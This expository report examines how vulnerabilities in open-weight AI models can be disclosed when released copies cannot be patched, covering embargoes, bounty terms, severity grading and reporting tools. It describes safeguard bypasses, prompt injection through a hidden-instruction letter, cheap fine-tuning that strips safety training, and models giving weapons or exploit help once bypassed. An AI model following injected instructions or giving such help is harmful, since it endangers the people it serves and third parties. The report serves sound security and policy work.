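# Disclosing vulnerabilities in open-weight AI models that cannot be recalled after release

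## Why a released model cannot be patched like other software

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way to handle a security flaw in software. The person who finds the flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the product, the company prepares a fix, and the public learns about the flaw afterwards. Security researchers and software companies have worked roughly this way for thirty years, and the European Union now requires software suppliers to have a policy for it.

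The usual way of disclosing software vulnerabilities depends on a fix that can reach the copies people already use. Developers of open-weight AI models let anyone download, keep and change their models, and they cannot fix a copy that someone else holds. For some flaws, the holder would not accept a fix anyway. It is unsettled what someone who finds a flaw in such a model should do, or whom they should tell.

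### Hosted and open-weight models

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output by calculating with a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves, so anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes how some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. A model offered this way is a hosted model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Open-weight models are not necessarily open source, because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out.

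Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what AI models can do, estimates that the most capable open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026.

The two kinds of release leave a developer with very different powers once the model is out:

| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Change the filters on inputs and outputs | Takes effect for every user at once | Anyone running a copy can switch the filters off |
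| Correct the model | The new version replaces the old one | The developer can publish a new version; each holder decides whether to use it |
| Suspend an abusive user | Possible | The holder needs no account |
| Watch for misuse | Possible | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
| Withdraw the model | Ends access | Can stop new downloads from the developer's own page; existing copies still work |

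A hosted system can be fixed or withdrawn quickly. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a hosted OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. The testers' demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. In June 2026, the US government shut off access to Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, an episode that Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

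None of this works on a copy on somebody else's computer. NTIA's *Public Safety*, another chapter of the 2024 report, concludes that the release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed". It adds that measures that help on a hosted model, such as moderating what people send it, do not reliably work on an open one. A developer can take its files down from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but people who already have them can pass them on by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that runs between users' machines and that no single party controls.

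OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the two open-weight models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these controls. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

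A little control remains after release. The largest models usually need commercial data-centre hardware, so NTIA expects a model's size and how heavily people use it to affect how far takedown requests can limit its spread. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that halting downloads can slow a model's spread and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. These measures reduce the number of old copies in use but do not repair any of them, and they have the least effect on people who want the old version specifically for what it lets them do.

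### What each step of disclosure is for

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines coordinated disclosure as a process in which the public learns of a vulnerability only after the vendor has received a report and had enough time to address it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has brokered such cases since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

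The private report goes to the vendor because usually only the vendor can repair the product. Even private reporting is unreliable in AI. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

The parties then agree on an embargo, a period in which they keep the flaw from the public. If the finder published at once, attackers could use the flaw while the vendor was still checking the report and writing and testing a patch. There is no agreed correct length for an embargo. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* says it depends whether 45 days is long enough and whether 90 is too short. CERT/CC also treats every embargo as provisional, since attackers are not bound by it and may find the flaw themselves. In 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure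 Security Agency (CISA) issued a guide, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. It warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

Once the patch is ready, the vendor and the finder publish the flaw so that users know there is something to install. The CISA guide cites CERT/CC's observation that fixes spread far less widely when the vendor does not mention the flaw they repair. But attackers read the announcement too, and they can study the patch to learn where the older version was weak. AI has made this easier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an October 2026 report in which the model GLM 5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser, already public but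 not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working exploits for six releases. A vendor who publishes a fix accepts the danger between publication and installation because installing the fix will end it.

For an open-weight model, that interval may never end, because the developer cannot deploy even a perfect correction to the copies already in use. The developer can still receive a report and work on a corrected version, although that is harder than fixing a line of code. Cattell and colleagues note that an ordinary vulnerability has clear remediation steps, whereas a flaw in a model may call for retraining, a different architecture or a new definition of what the model is for.

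The case for an embargo is also weaker when no patch can reach the copies that matter. Keeping users uninformed for three months is worthwhile if fewer of them are exposed at the end than at the beginning, but without such a patch, the finder faces much the same choice on day 90 as on day one. An embargo may still benefit other parties. NTIA records that a method for bypassing the safeguards of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude, which are hosted, and the developers of a hosted model can act on a warning if they get it in time.

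CERT/CC's guidance for ordinary software covers similar cases. Under its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a finder has effectively no further obligation to coordinate with a vendor that declines to act on a report, and may publish. CERT/CC also favours a shorter embargo and more publicity when a flaw may affect many people through the products of firms that the original vendor cannot identify, partly because those firms learn of the flaw through publication. A developer of an open-weight model has no list of the people who hold it, so on this reasoning a finder should publish early. This assumes that the unknown holders will use the news to protect themselves, which is true for some flaws, but for others the holders are the people from whom everyone else needs protection.

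### Whom the flaw harms

An operator-facing flaw lets an outsider harm the person or firm running the model. Suppose an insurance company uses an open-weight model as an assistant that reads incoming letters. Someone sends a letter with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and discloses another customer's file. This harms the insurer as well as that customer, so the insurer has good reason to install a corrected model, put a filter in front of the old one, or take the assistant offline until a fix exists. Open weights make this harder because nobody can push the repair to the insurer, but its position resembles that of any company with an unpatched server.

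A misuse flaw benefits the person running the model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is an input or alteration that makes a model give the help it would otherwise refuse. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home and uses a bypass to get help with a chemical weapon does not want the flaw fixed, so they will keep the old version if the developer publishes a corrected one. A warning does not protect the people the weapon might hurt, who do not run the model and may never have heard of it.

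CISA made this distinction in its 2024 response to NTIA. Two of its officials, Cable and Black, explain it in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*. They separate harms that a model's deployer deliberately seeks, such as cyberattacks or non-consensual intimate imagery, from harms that the deployer does not want, such as a vulnerability in a model that a critical infrastructure company runs. They consider protection "more readily possible" against the unwanted harms because the deployer also wants to prevent them. They expect malicious deployers to get around many protections against the deliberate harms, and they look to defences outside the model, such as software that resists attack whatever tool the attacker uses. The terms "operator-facing flaw" and "misuse flaw" are not CISA's, and neither is established.

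Official terminology does not always distinguish the two. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a blog post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that counts jailbreaking, the hijacking of AI agents and indirect prompt injection (the trick in the insurer's letter) all as ways of bypassing safeguards. The grouping makes some sense, since one weakness can do both kinds of damage. Which kind a bypass belongs to can also depend on who runs the copy and what that person wants from it. A firm that offers customers a chatbot built on an open-weight model does not want them to extract weapons advice from it, so the firm will welcome a fix that a private holder of the same weights would ignore.

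Someone who has the weights may not need an input that bypasses the model's refusals, because fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can remove them. NTIA cites a 2023 experiment that removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while preserving the model's performance. A newly found bypass adds little to what someone able to fine-tune the model could already do. It may add more for someone without that skill, and still more if it also works on hosted models, whose weights an attacker cannot access.

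### Contracts that nobody can change

Cryptocurrency developers have dealt with unpatchable code for a decade. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in matching copies. Many smart contracts hold money and pay it out automatically. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for these programs, the author of an ordinary contract cannot edit its code after deploying it. A contract whose code nobody can change is called immutable. Authors often prefer immutable contracts because people are more willing to deposit money when they know that nobody can later rewrite the rules and take it.

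Other developers keep some control over their contracts. In the common form of upgradeable contract, a front contract holds the money and passes each request to separate code, and an administrator can repair a flaw by pointing the front contract at new code. A pause switch lets whoever holds a particular key stop some of a contract's functions, such as withdrawals or trades, while its developers work out what to do. A time delay requires an administrator to announce a change some time before it takes effect, sometimes several days. This protects depositors against a dishonest administrator, because they can inspect the change and leave if they dislike it. But it also makes a repair public before it takes effect, which creates the same dangerous interval as the Firefox fixes.

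In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. Since then, developers and people who find flaws have repeatedly had to decide what to say about code they could not change. No other field offers as close a record of disclosure without a patch. The record is unusually easy to check because a public blockchain timestamps every transaction, which shows whether a theft followed an announcement and how soon. Developers copy popular contracts, flaws included, much as people copy and modify models, so the original authors may not know everyone who is exposed.

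The comparison with smart contracts fits operator-facing flaws better than misuse flaws. People with money in a faulty contract want to protect it, and after a warning they can withdraw it if the contract still allows withdrawals. Defenders have sometimes used the flaw themselves to move money out before a thief could, which is known as a counter-exploit. When a bypass helps someone build a weapon, there is no comparable asset to move to safety. Lessons from crypto about warning the owners of exposed assets therefore need care when the model's owner is the source of the danger.

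### Four views of what a finder should do

CERT/CC places every disclosure somewhere between telling everyone everything immediately and never telling anyone anything. Its *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* refers to earlier Carnegie Mellon research that found neither extreme socially optimal, and presents coordinated disclosure as a reasonable balance. That balance is harder to strike when waiting will not lead to a patch, and there are four competing views on what to do.

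One view is that the finder should follow the usual practice of telling the developer first and publishing after a limited period, because the developer can still correct later versions, protect hosted services and warn others. A second is that the finder should publish at once, because secrecy cannot repair the copies already in circulation and leaves the people who run them unable to defend themselves. A third is that the finder should withhold the details, perhaps permanently, because a working method stays useful to attackers for as long as the old copies exist. A fourth is that effort should shift to before release, when the developer can still change the model or decide not to publish its weights.

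## The case for telling the developer first and publishing later

Supporters of coordinated disclosure for AI point to its record in software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as a hard-won compromise after a long dispute between researchers and vendors. The finder stays silent for a few months, and in exchange the vendor can no longer keep the flaw secret indefinitely. The compromise seems to have worked. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that credits outside reports with better security in several industries and much faster patches.

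Barton-Cooper has found universal bypasses, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in several families of models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit whose testers have found such bypasses in models from every frontier developer. In their view, a developer who hears of a bypass "can usually implement a fix". But a finder with nobody to tell may post it online before a fix exists, out of frustration or to pressure the developer to act, and Anthropic has warned that a malicious finder might sell it. Supporters want a trusted private channel to make both outcomes less likely.

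The clearest example of a fix comes from a hosted model. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a technique that bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic describes what followed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the technique. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the controls took effect, with the new classifier in place for every user.

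The handling of the bypass was less orderly than its repair. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the Commerce Department stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access. Supporters of coordinated disclosure want rules that settle in advance what counts as a flaw, who receives the report, how serious the flaw is, and when the finder may go public.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

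Developers and finders often cannot agree on whether an AI model has a flaw, though they usually can agree on whether ordinary software has a vulnerability. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, and one bad answer may fall within its known error rate. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues addressed this with Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, an early proposal for applying coordinated disclosure to AI. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intent and scope, which the developer states in a model card, a document that accompanies the model. The intent covers what the model is for, with measurable targets where possible (one of their examples is a malware detector that wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand). The scope covers the model's limits and known problems.

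A finder submits inputs that led the model to produce outputs it should not have, and argues that these samples contradict the model card. The developer checks that the samples support the claim and then decides whether the behaviour is in scope. It may also reject the report on statistical grounds, for example because the finder picked unrepresentative samples. A finder whose report is rejected can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the developer would not show the finder. Cattell and colleagues consider the panel necessary because, in ordinary disclosure, a rejected finder can only go public. They also want developers to keep accepted samples and rerun them on later versions, since a flaw that disappears from one version can return in the next.

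Longpre and colleagues cite Google researchers as an example of good timing. The researchers found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately, and published after the customary 90 days. Organisers later tested a flaw-reporting process at the hacker conference DEF CON 32, with an independent panel to settle disputes. Longpre and colleagues regard that event as evidence that structured outside testing is feasible at scale.

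The UK AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), a joint project with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), applies vulnerability disclosure only to safeguard bypasses. The agencies propose bug bounties, which pay for reports, and programmes that accept reports without paying for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists their main principles. A developer should define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what success looks like, review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

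The agencies are more cautious than Barton-Cooper and Gleave about what this will achieve. They warn that sorting reports may take a lot of work and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they also want the developer to have a mature disclosure process first, because a developer without one may mishandle reports. Their advice draws partly on the Institute's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents, run by the company Gray Swan.

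### What developers accept now

Finders often have nowhere to send a private report. Piao and colleagues surveyed public policies and found no reporting channel at 36% of AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. For each company, they looked for a disclosure policy in the standard file where websites list security contacts, on the main bug bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the company's own site. They found 168 policy documents, and 48 vendors whose policies mention AI vulnerabilities. Two researchers separately classified a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement) before one of them classified the rest.

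Piao and colleagues could not see the terms of invitation-only programmes, so their method does not account for them. A vendor may also accept AI vulnerability reports even if its policy does not mention AI. For example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor has patched AI vulnerabilities that its policy does not mention.

Under the 48 policies, vendors mostly accept reports of operator-facing flaws and reject reports of misuse flaws. All nine vendors that list unauthorised access to data accept reports of it, as do ten of the 14 that list prompt injection, but only three of the 11 that mention jailbreaking accept reports of that. Google's explanation is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", but a misuse flaw can do damage far outside the session.

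Some vendors also doubt that they could act on such reports. OpenAI told researchers that model safety issues "cannot be fixed directly", and Google thinks fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to methods that block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 classifier supports their view on one narrow technique, but it does not settle whether developers can keep up with universal bypasses. In earlier research, one of the two combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two out of four frontier models.

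Barton-Cooper and Gleave also compared what the leading developers offered someone with a bypass to report in August 2026:

| Developer | Where a finder could report a bypass | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for bypasses related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Admission to the programme and a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, outputs and findings |
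| Anthropic (the same weapons) | Bounty | Admission and a non-disclosure agreement that applies even after a fix |
| Anthropic (cyberattacks) | Programme for Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, with no non-disclosure agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | No place to describe a method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Outside the company's bounty |
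| Meta | No route identified | Excluded from its disclosure programme |

Having an email address for a developer does not guarantee a substantive reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal bypass, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Developers may stay silent because they lack staff or because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known risk could later help someone who sues them for negligence.

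Unlike an embargo, which ends, a non-disclosure agreement can bind the finder indefinitely. A finder who signs one may not be free to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's programme on weapons-related bypasses forbids participants to discuss even resolved ones without its consent. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy before a fix prevents harm, but they think the present terms protect developers' reputations more than the public.

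Anthropic's cyber programme is much closer to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. Finders can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same bypass to any other affected vendor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown, because Anthropic keeps its weapons programme closed even though the danger there is at least as great.

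They ask every frontier developer for four changes that need no new institution:

- Non-disclosure agreements should cover only full prompts and harmful outputs. Finders should be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to inform governments and other affected developers at any time.
- Each developer should publish the criteria by which it grades a bypass, preferably with an appeal to an independent expert.
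- Reporting routes should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Some bounties now run for only a month or two and target one product.
- Developers should regularly share data on bypasses and on defences with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered an agreement among its members for this.

### Grading how serious a bypass is

Developers now judge how serious the bypasses in their own models are, often by unpublished criteria. They have a reason to underrate them, because each serious finding undercuts their safety claims. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that one developer might barely care about a finding that another puts in its top category.

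The Fable 5 case shows how widely informed people can disagree about how serious a bypass is. The government thought this one serious enough to warrant export controls. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Moussouris saw a copy of Amazon's findings and concluded that the prompts supported defensive security work.

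Afterwards, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different targets or types of attack does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the bypass into a working attack?
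- How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If a bypass gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. One that lets a model find it today rates zero, because every scanner already detects it. Severity on this scale therefore depends on the date. It also depends on secrecy, because a technique scores nothing for availability while a trusted finder keeps it confidential and the maximum once it is public.

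The draft covers only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it but want equivalents for other catastrophic risks and a standard that no single vendor controls.

### A coordinator between finders and developers

A universal bypass may work on the models of several competing companies. CERT/CC handles the equivalent problem in software by taking one report, identifying the affected vendors, coordinating fixes and publishing an advisory when the fixes are ready. No vendor can suppress the finding, because CERT/CC has it too. CERT/CC applied this procedure to machine learning in 2019, when it published a note on a way to bypass malware detection in Cylance's antivirus products. However, Cattell and colleagues observe that the flaw never received an entry in CVE, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

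Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for AI, independent of the developers. It would accept reports all year from users and researchers after checking who they are. It would grade every report by one standard and have outside specialists confirm that dangerous-looking outputs are dangerous. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help the developers share defences. When the embargo ended, it would help finders publish under their own names, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on how often bypasses occur and how long each developer takes to fix them.

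FLARE-AI, a reporting tool released in July 2026, provides part of the infrastructure for reporting flaws to developers. Its makers, Longpre and colleagues, first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and several public databases of AI incidents. Three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest seven, so anyone reporting a flaw that affected several companies had to write it up several times in different ways. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and found that people reporting flaws wanted short forms while recipients wanted detail.

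Someone reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the software directs them to specialist authorities instead. Otherwise, their answers determine which further questions appear, and only six fields are compulsory. The software then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the model named in it, such as the developer, coordinators and incident databases. The finder can send the report to all the recipients they choose at once, or download it without sending it. One option submits the report directly to CERT/CC's coordination process.

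FLARE-AI makes reporting easier, but recipients may still ignore the reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. They have tested early versions of FLARE-AI with security researchers but have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They acknowledge that collecting information about unfixed flaws creates a target for attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

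Open-weight models fit this design only in part. Hugging Face helped develop FLARE-AI, and one of the lead researchers works there. But Longpre and colleagues do not treat open weights as a separate case, and they leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work. Routing reports by model name will reach the original developer of a Llama model, but will not by itself reach the companies that run copies or the people who have published altered versions.

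*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) suggests a system that could narrow that gap. Coordination centres would label each report and let organisations subscribe to labels, so Meta would follow "Llama 3.3" and a government agency would follow anything that affects cybersecurity. A company that runs Llama 3.3 for its customers could follow the same label as Meta. During an embargo, though, the centre would have to vet its subscribers, because attackers could join a list open to everyone who holds the model.

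### What an embargo buys when the weights are public

Most of these proposals depend on the developer being able to deploy a fix. The clearinghouse would base the length of its embargo on how long a fix should reasonably take. NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, part of the groundwork for the British principles, recommends a dedicated contact so that a report reaches the people "who can help fix the issue". For an open-weight model, those people can fix the next version but not the copies already in use. The British agencies leave two related questions to further research: how to handle attacks that transfer between models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use.

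Cattell and colleagues provide for flaws that nobody will fix, but their approach could keep those flaws out of the process altogether. In their scheme, a model's scope serves mainly to exclude known problems that the developer has no intention or ability to resolve within a year. One of their sample statements describes a language model with no protections and declares prompt injection out of scope. They note that Mistral released a base model for others to build into larger systems, and that this purpose in effect rules out many reports. A developer of open-weight models could exclude unpatchable flaws in the same way. As a partial remedy, the panel can recommend disclosing an out-of-scope problem that arises in common use.

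The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft lets assessors raise a bypass's severity level when no near-term mitigation exists. Anthropic has in mind weaknesses that will take a long time to patch, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to copies of an open-weight model that nobody can patch.

A private report is still worth making when the weights are public, because the developer can use it to train a corrected successor and check that the flaw does not come back. A public post would give the developer the same details, however. Delaying publication is a separate step, and it helps only people who can act before the flaw becomes public.

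Companies that run open-weight models as a service are one such group. They can put a filter in front of the model that their customers cannot remove, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An attacker with suitable hardware can avoid the filter by running a private copy, so the benefit is probably larger for the biggest models than for one that fits on a laptop.

When a bypass for an open-weight model also works on hosted models, as the one for Llama 2 did, the developers of the hosted models have more to gain from an early warning. Their models are usually more capable, and they can block the technique before it becomes widely known. This is the strongest reason for an embargo on a flaw in an open-weight model. Non-disclosure agreements do the most damage in these cases because they can stop the finder from warning those developers.

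When a flaw is operator-facing, telling the developer first also helps the people running their own copies. The developer can use the embargo to prepare a filter, a safer configuration or a corrected version, so operators have something to install on the day they learn of the flaw.

It is not clear that any of these groups needs a long embargo. Anthropic built and deployed its classifier in less than three weeks, though it was under heavy government pressure and the bypass was narrow. An embargo should last as long as hosted services need to protect themselves, and if Anthropic's case is any guide, that may be well short of 90 days.

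An embargo can only delay someone who runs a private copy in order to misuse it, and perhaps not by much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in bypass techniques. If simple combinations of public methods yield hundreds of bypasses, keeping one secret leaves such a group with plenty of others. Delay does have some value on Anthropic's scale, because a bypass becomes less severe as other tools catch up with the model it unlocks. But potential victims are no safer, because the same dangerous help has become available elsewhere.

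Publishing after the embargo is also harder to justify for a misuse flaw, because the method still works on every old copy and readers would include the people most likely to abuse it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's terms would reduce this risk, since the finder could describe the work in general terms and keep the full prompts confidential. However, a hosting company needs the method itself to check whether its own filter stops the bypass.

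## The case for publishing at once

Gleave supports coordinated disclosure, but FAR.AI, the organisation he runs, does not use it for every flaw. According to *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), FAR.AI reports patchable flaws to the developer and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community, to give companies, policymakers and researchers the information they need to make decisions. An embargo would keep that information from them without speeding up a repair.

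### What people can do without a patch

Anyone running a model with an operator-facing flaw has a strong claim to hear about it early, because they can often protect themselves without changing the weights. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the home of CERT/CC, discusses a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides the wearer from two popular person-detection models. Nobody knows how to repair the models, but a site that relies on one could make everyone wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras, which are much harder to fool with clothing. Spring and colleagues expect owners who learn of such flaws to reconsider whether they need the system and how they protect it, and write that this may be the best response available until researchers find better fixes.

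Similarly, the insurer whose assistant reads incoming letters could cut off the assistant's access to other customers' files on the day it heard of the flaw, but during an embargo it would leave that access in place. For the same reason, some crypto projects have publicly warned users about contracts they could not repair.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a thought experiment, devised by Kohno and colleagues, about a vulnerable medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw would respect patients' right to make decisions about their own bodies, but it would also worry them. Kohno and colleagues show that different moral theories support different answers. Lent and colleagues use the case as an example of when a finder may need to go public, since there is no company to coordinate with. The developer of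 an open-weight model usually still exists, but it can do little more for copies already released than the defunct manufacturer can for its implants.

Buyers need evidence too, preferably before they adopt a model. Leading open-weight models had been downloaded about 400 million times from Hugging Face by August 2025, according to Cisco, a networking and security company. It found that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not address safety or security in the technical reports for models it examined. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), commissioned by the cloud hosting company Ubicloud, says that independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. Özcan and colleagues found wide differences in safety practices between developers and between countries, with no commonly adopted standards. Regulators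 will struggle to set good standards if the evidence is shared only with developers.

A private report may also achieve nothing. Piao and colleagues cite Boucher and colleagues, who reported a weakness in several commercial language models but received little response, and most of the providers did not fix it at the time. About a third of companies whose disclosure policies mention AI do not commit to a response time. The share is more than two-thirds among companies whose policies do not mention AI.

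### Existence, severity and method

A finder who decides to publish at once still has to decide how much to publish. There are three levels of detail:

| What the finder publishes | What defenders can do with it | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the model has a certain kind of flaw | Restrict what the model can reach, or stop using it | A reason to look for the flaw |
| Severity: how often an attack works, what it costs and what harm it allows | Compare models and decide how much protection to add | A guide to the weakest model |
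| Method: the prompts, code or steps that reproduce the attack | Check the finding, test filters and train later models | A working attack |

The case for immediate publication is strongest for a vulnerability's existence and severity. An insurer, for example, can restrict its AI assistant's access without knowing the exact wording of a malicious letter, although it needs that wording to test a filter.

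FAR.AI has published the severity of vulnerabilities in hosted models without the methods for exploiting them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by the estimated cost of reliably getting past their safeguards to obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The ranking can help buyers choose a safer model and attackers choose an easier target, but attackers still have to find a way past the safeguards.

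*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over long conversations, goes a little further. It names the general kinds of framing that worked against models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Earlier research had described all of these framings. The study omits the exact prompts and the descriptions of two of the harmful objectives it tested, but researchers can ask the author for them.

### The custom of publishing attacks

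Machine-learning researchers have long published attacks without notifying anyone first, which Spring and colleagues call a "zero notification paradigm". This is partly because they often study general techniques that no company owns. In 2020, CERT/CC published a note warning that attackers can fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. Nobody maintains gradient descent, and there is no list of the products that depend on it. Researchers already knew about the problem. By then, one widely followed list included more than 1,900 papers since 2014 on attacking and defending machine learning.

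Spring and colleagues thought it "almost certain" that this custom, when applied to products, would conflict with the software-security custom of warning vendors in advance, but they did not predict which would prevail. They imagined a researcher posting a flaw online overnight and the flaw receiving a CVE entry because it affected a widely used product. The vendor would expect advance warning, and the researcher would see no reason to have given it. Spring and colleagues also doubted that academics, who are under pressure to share results quickly, would agree to wait.

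The academic custom of publishing at once has lasted. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. None reported coordinated disclosure, even when the researchers had attacked proprietary models such as OpenAI's. Many of the other papers tested ageing models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, so a private warning would have been less useful. About half of the 80 papers did not discuss ethics.

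Publishing a paper does not always mean releasing a working attack. Lent and colleagues found no usable code for 36% of the papers they examined. They criticise this because defenders then lose time rebuilding the attack before they can test against it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half of the papers released source code or prompts, and three of the research teams had contacted a model's provider about dangerous capabilities.

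Researchers have reasons for the custom other than speed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends the release of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for comparing bypasses and defences, arguing that the code for most attacks is already public and that developers can train models on known attacks to make them more robust. The researchers still shared their results with leading AI companies before publication. The *ADVERSA* researcher did not notify the three companies, reasoning that the study had found no new technical vulnerability. By this reasoning, researchers need to warn companies only about new vulnerabilities, but a company may not realise that an old technique still works on its latest model.

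### Cisco's test of eight open-weight models

In November 2025, Cisco published the results of attacks on eight open-weight models but kept the attacks themselves private. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) wrote *Death by a Thousand Prompts* to tell people who build on these models how well the safeguards hold up.

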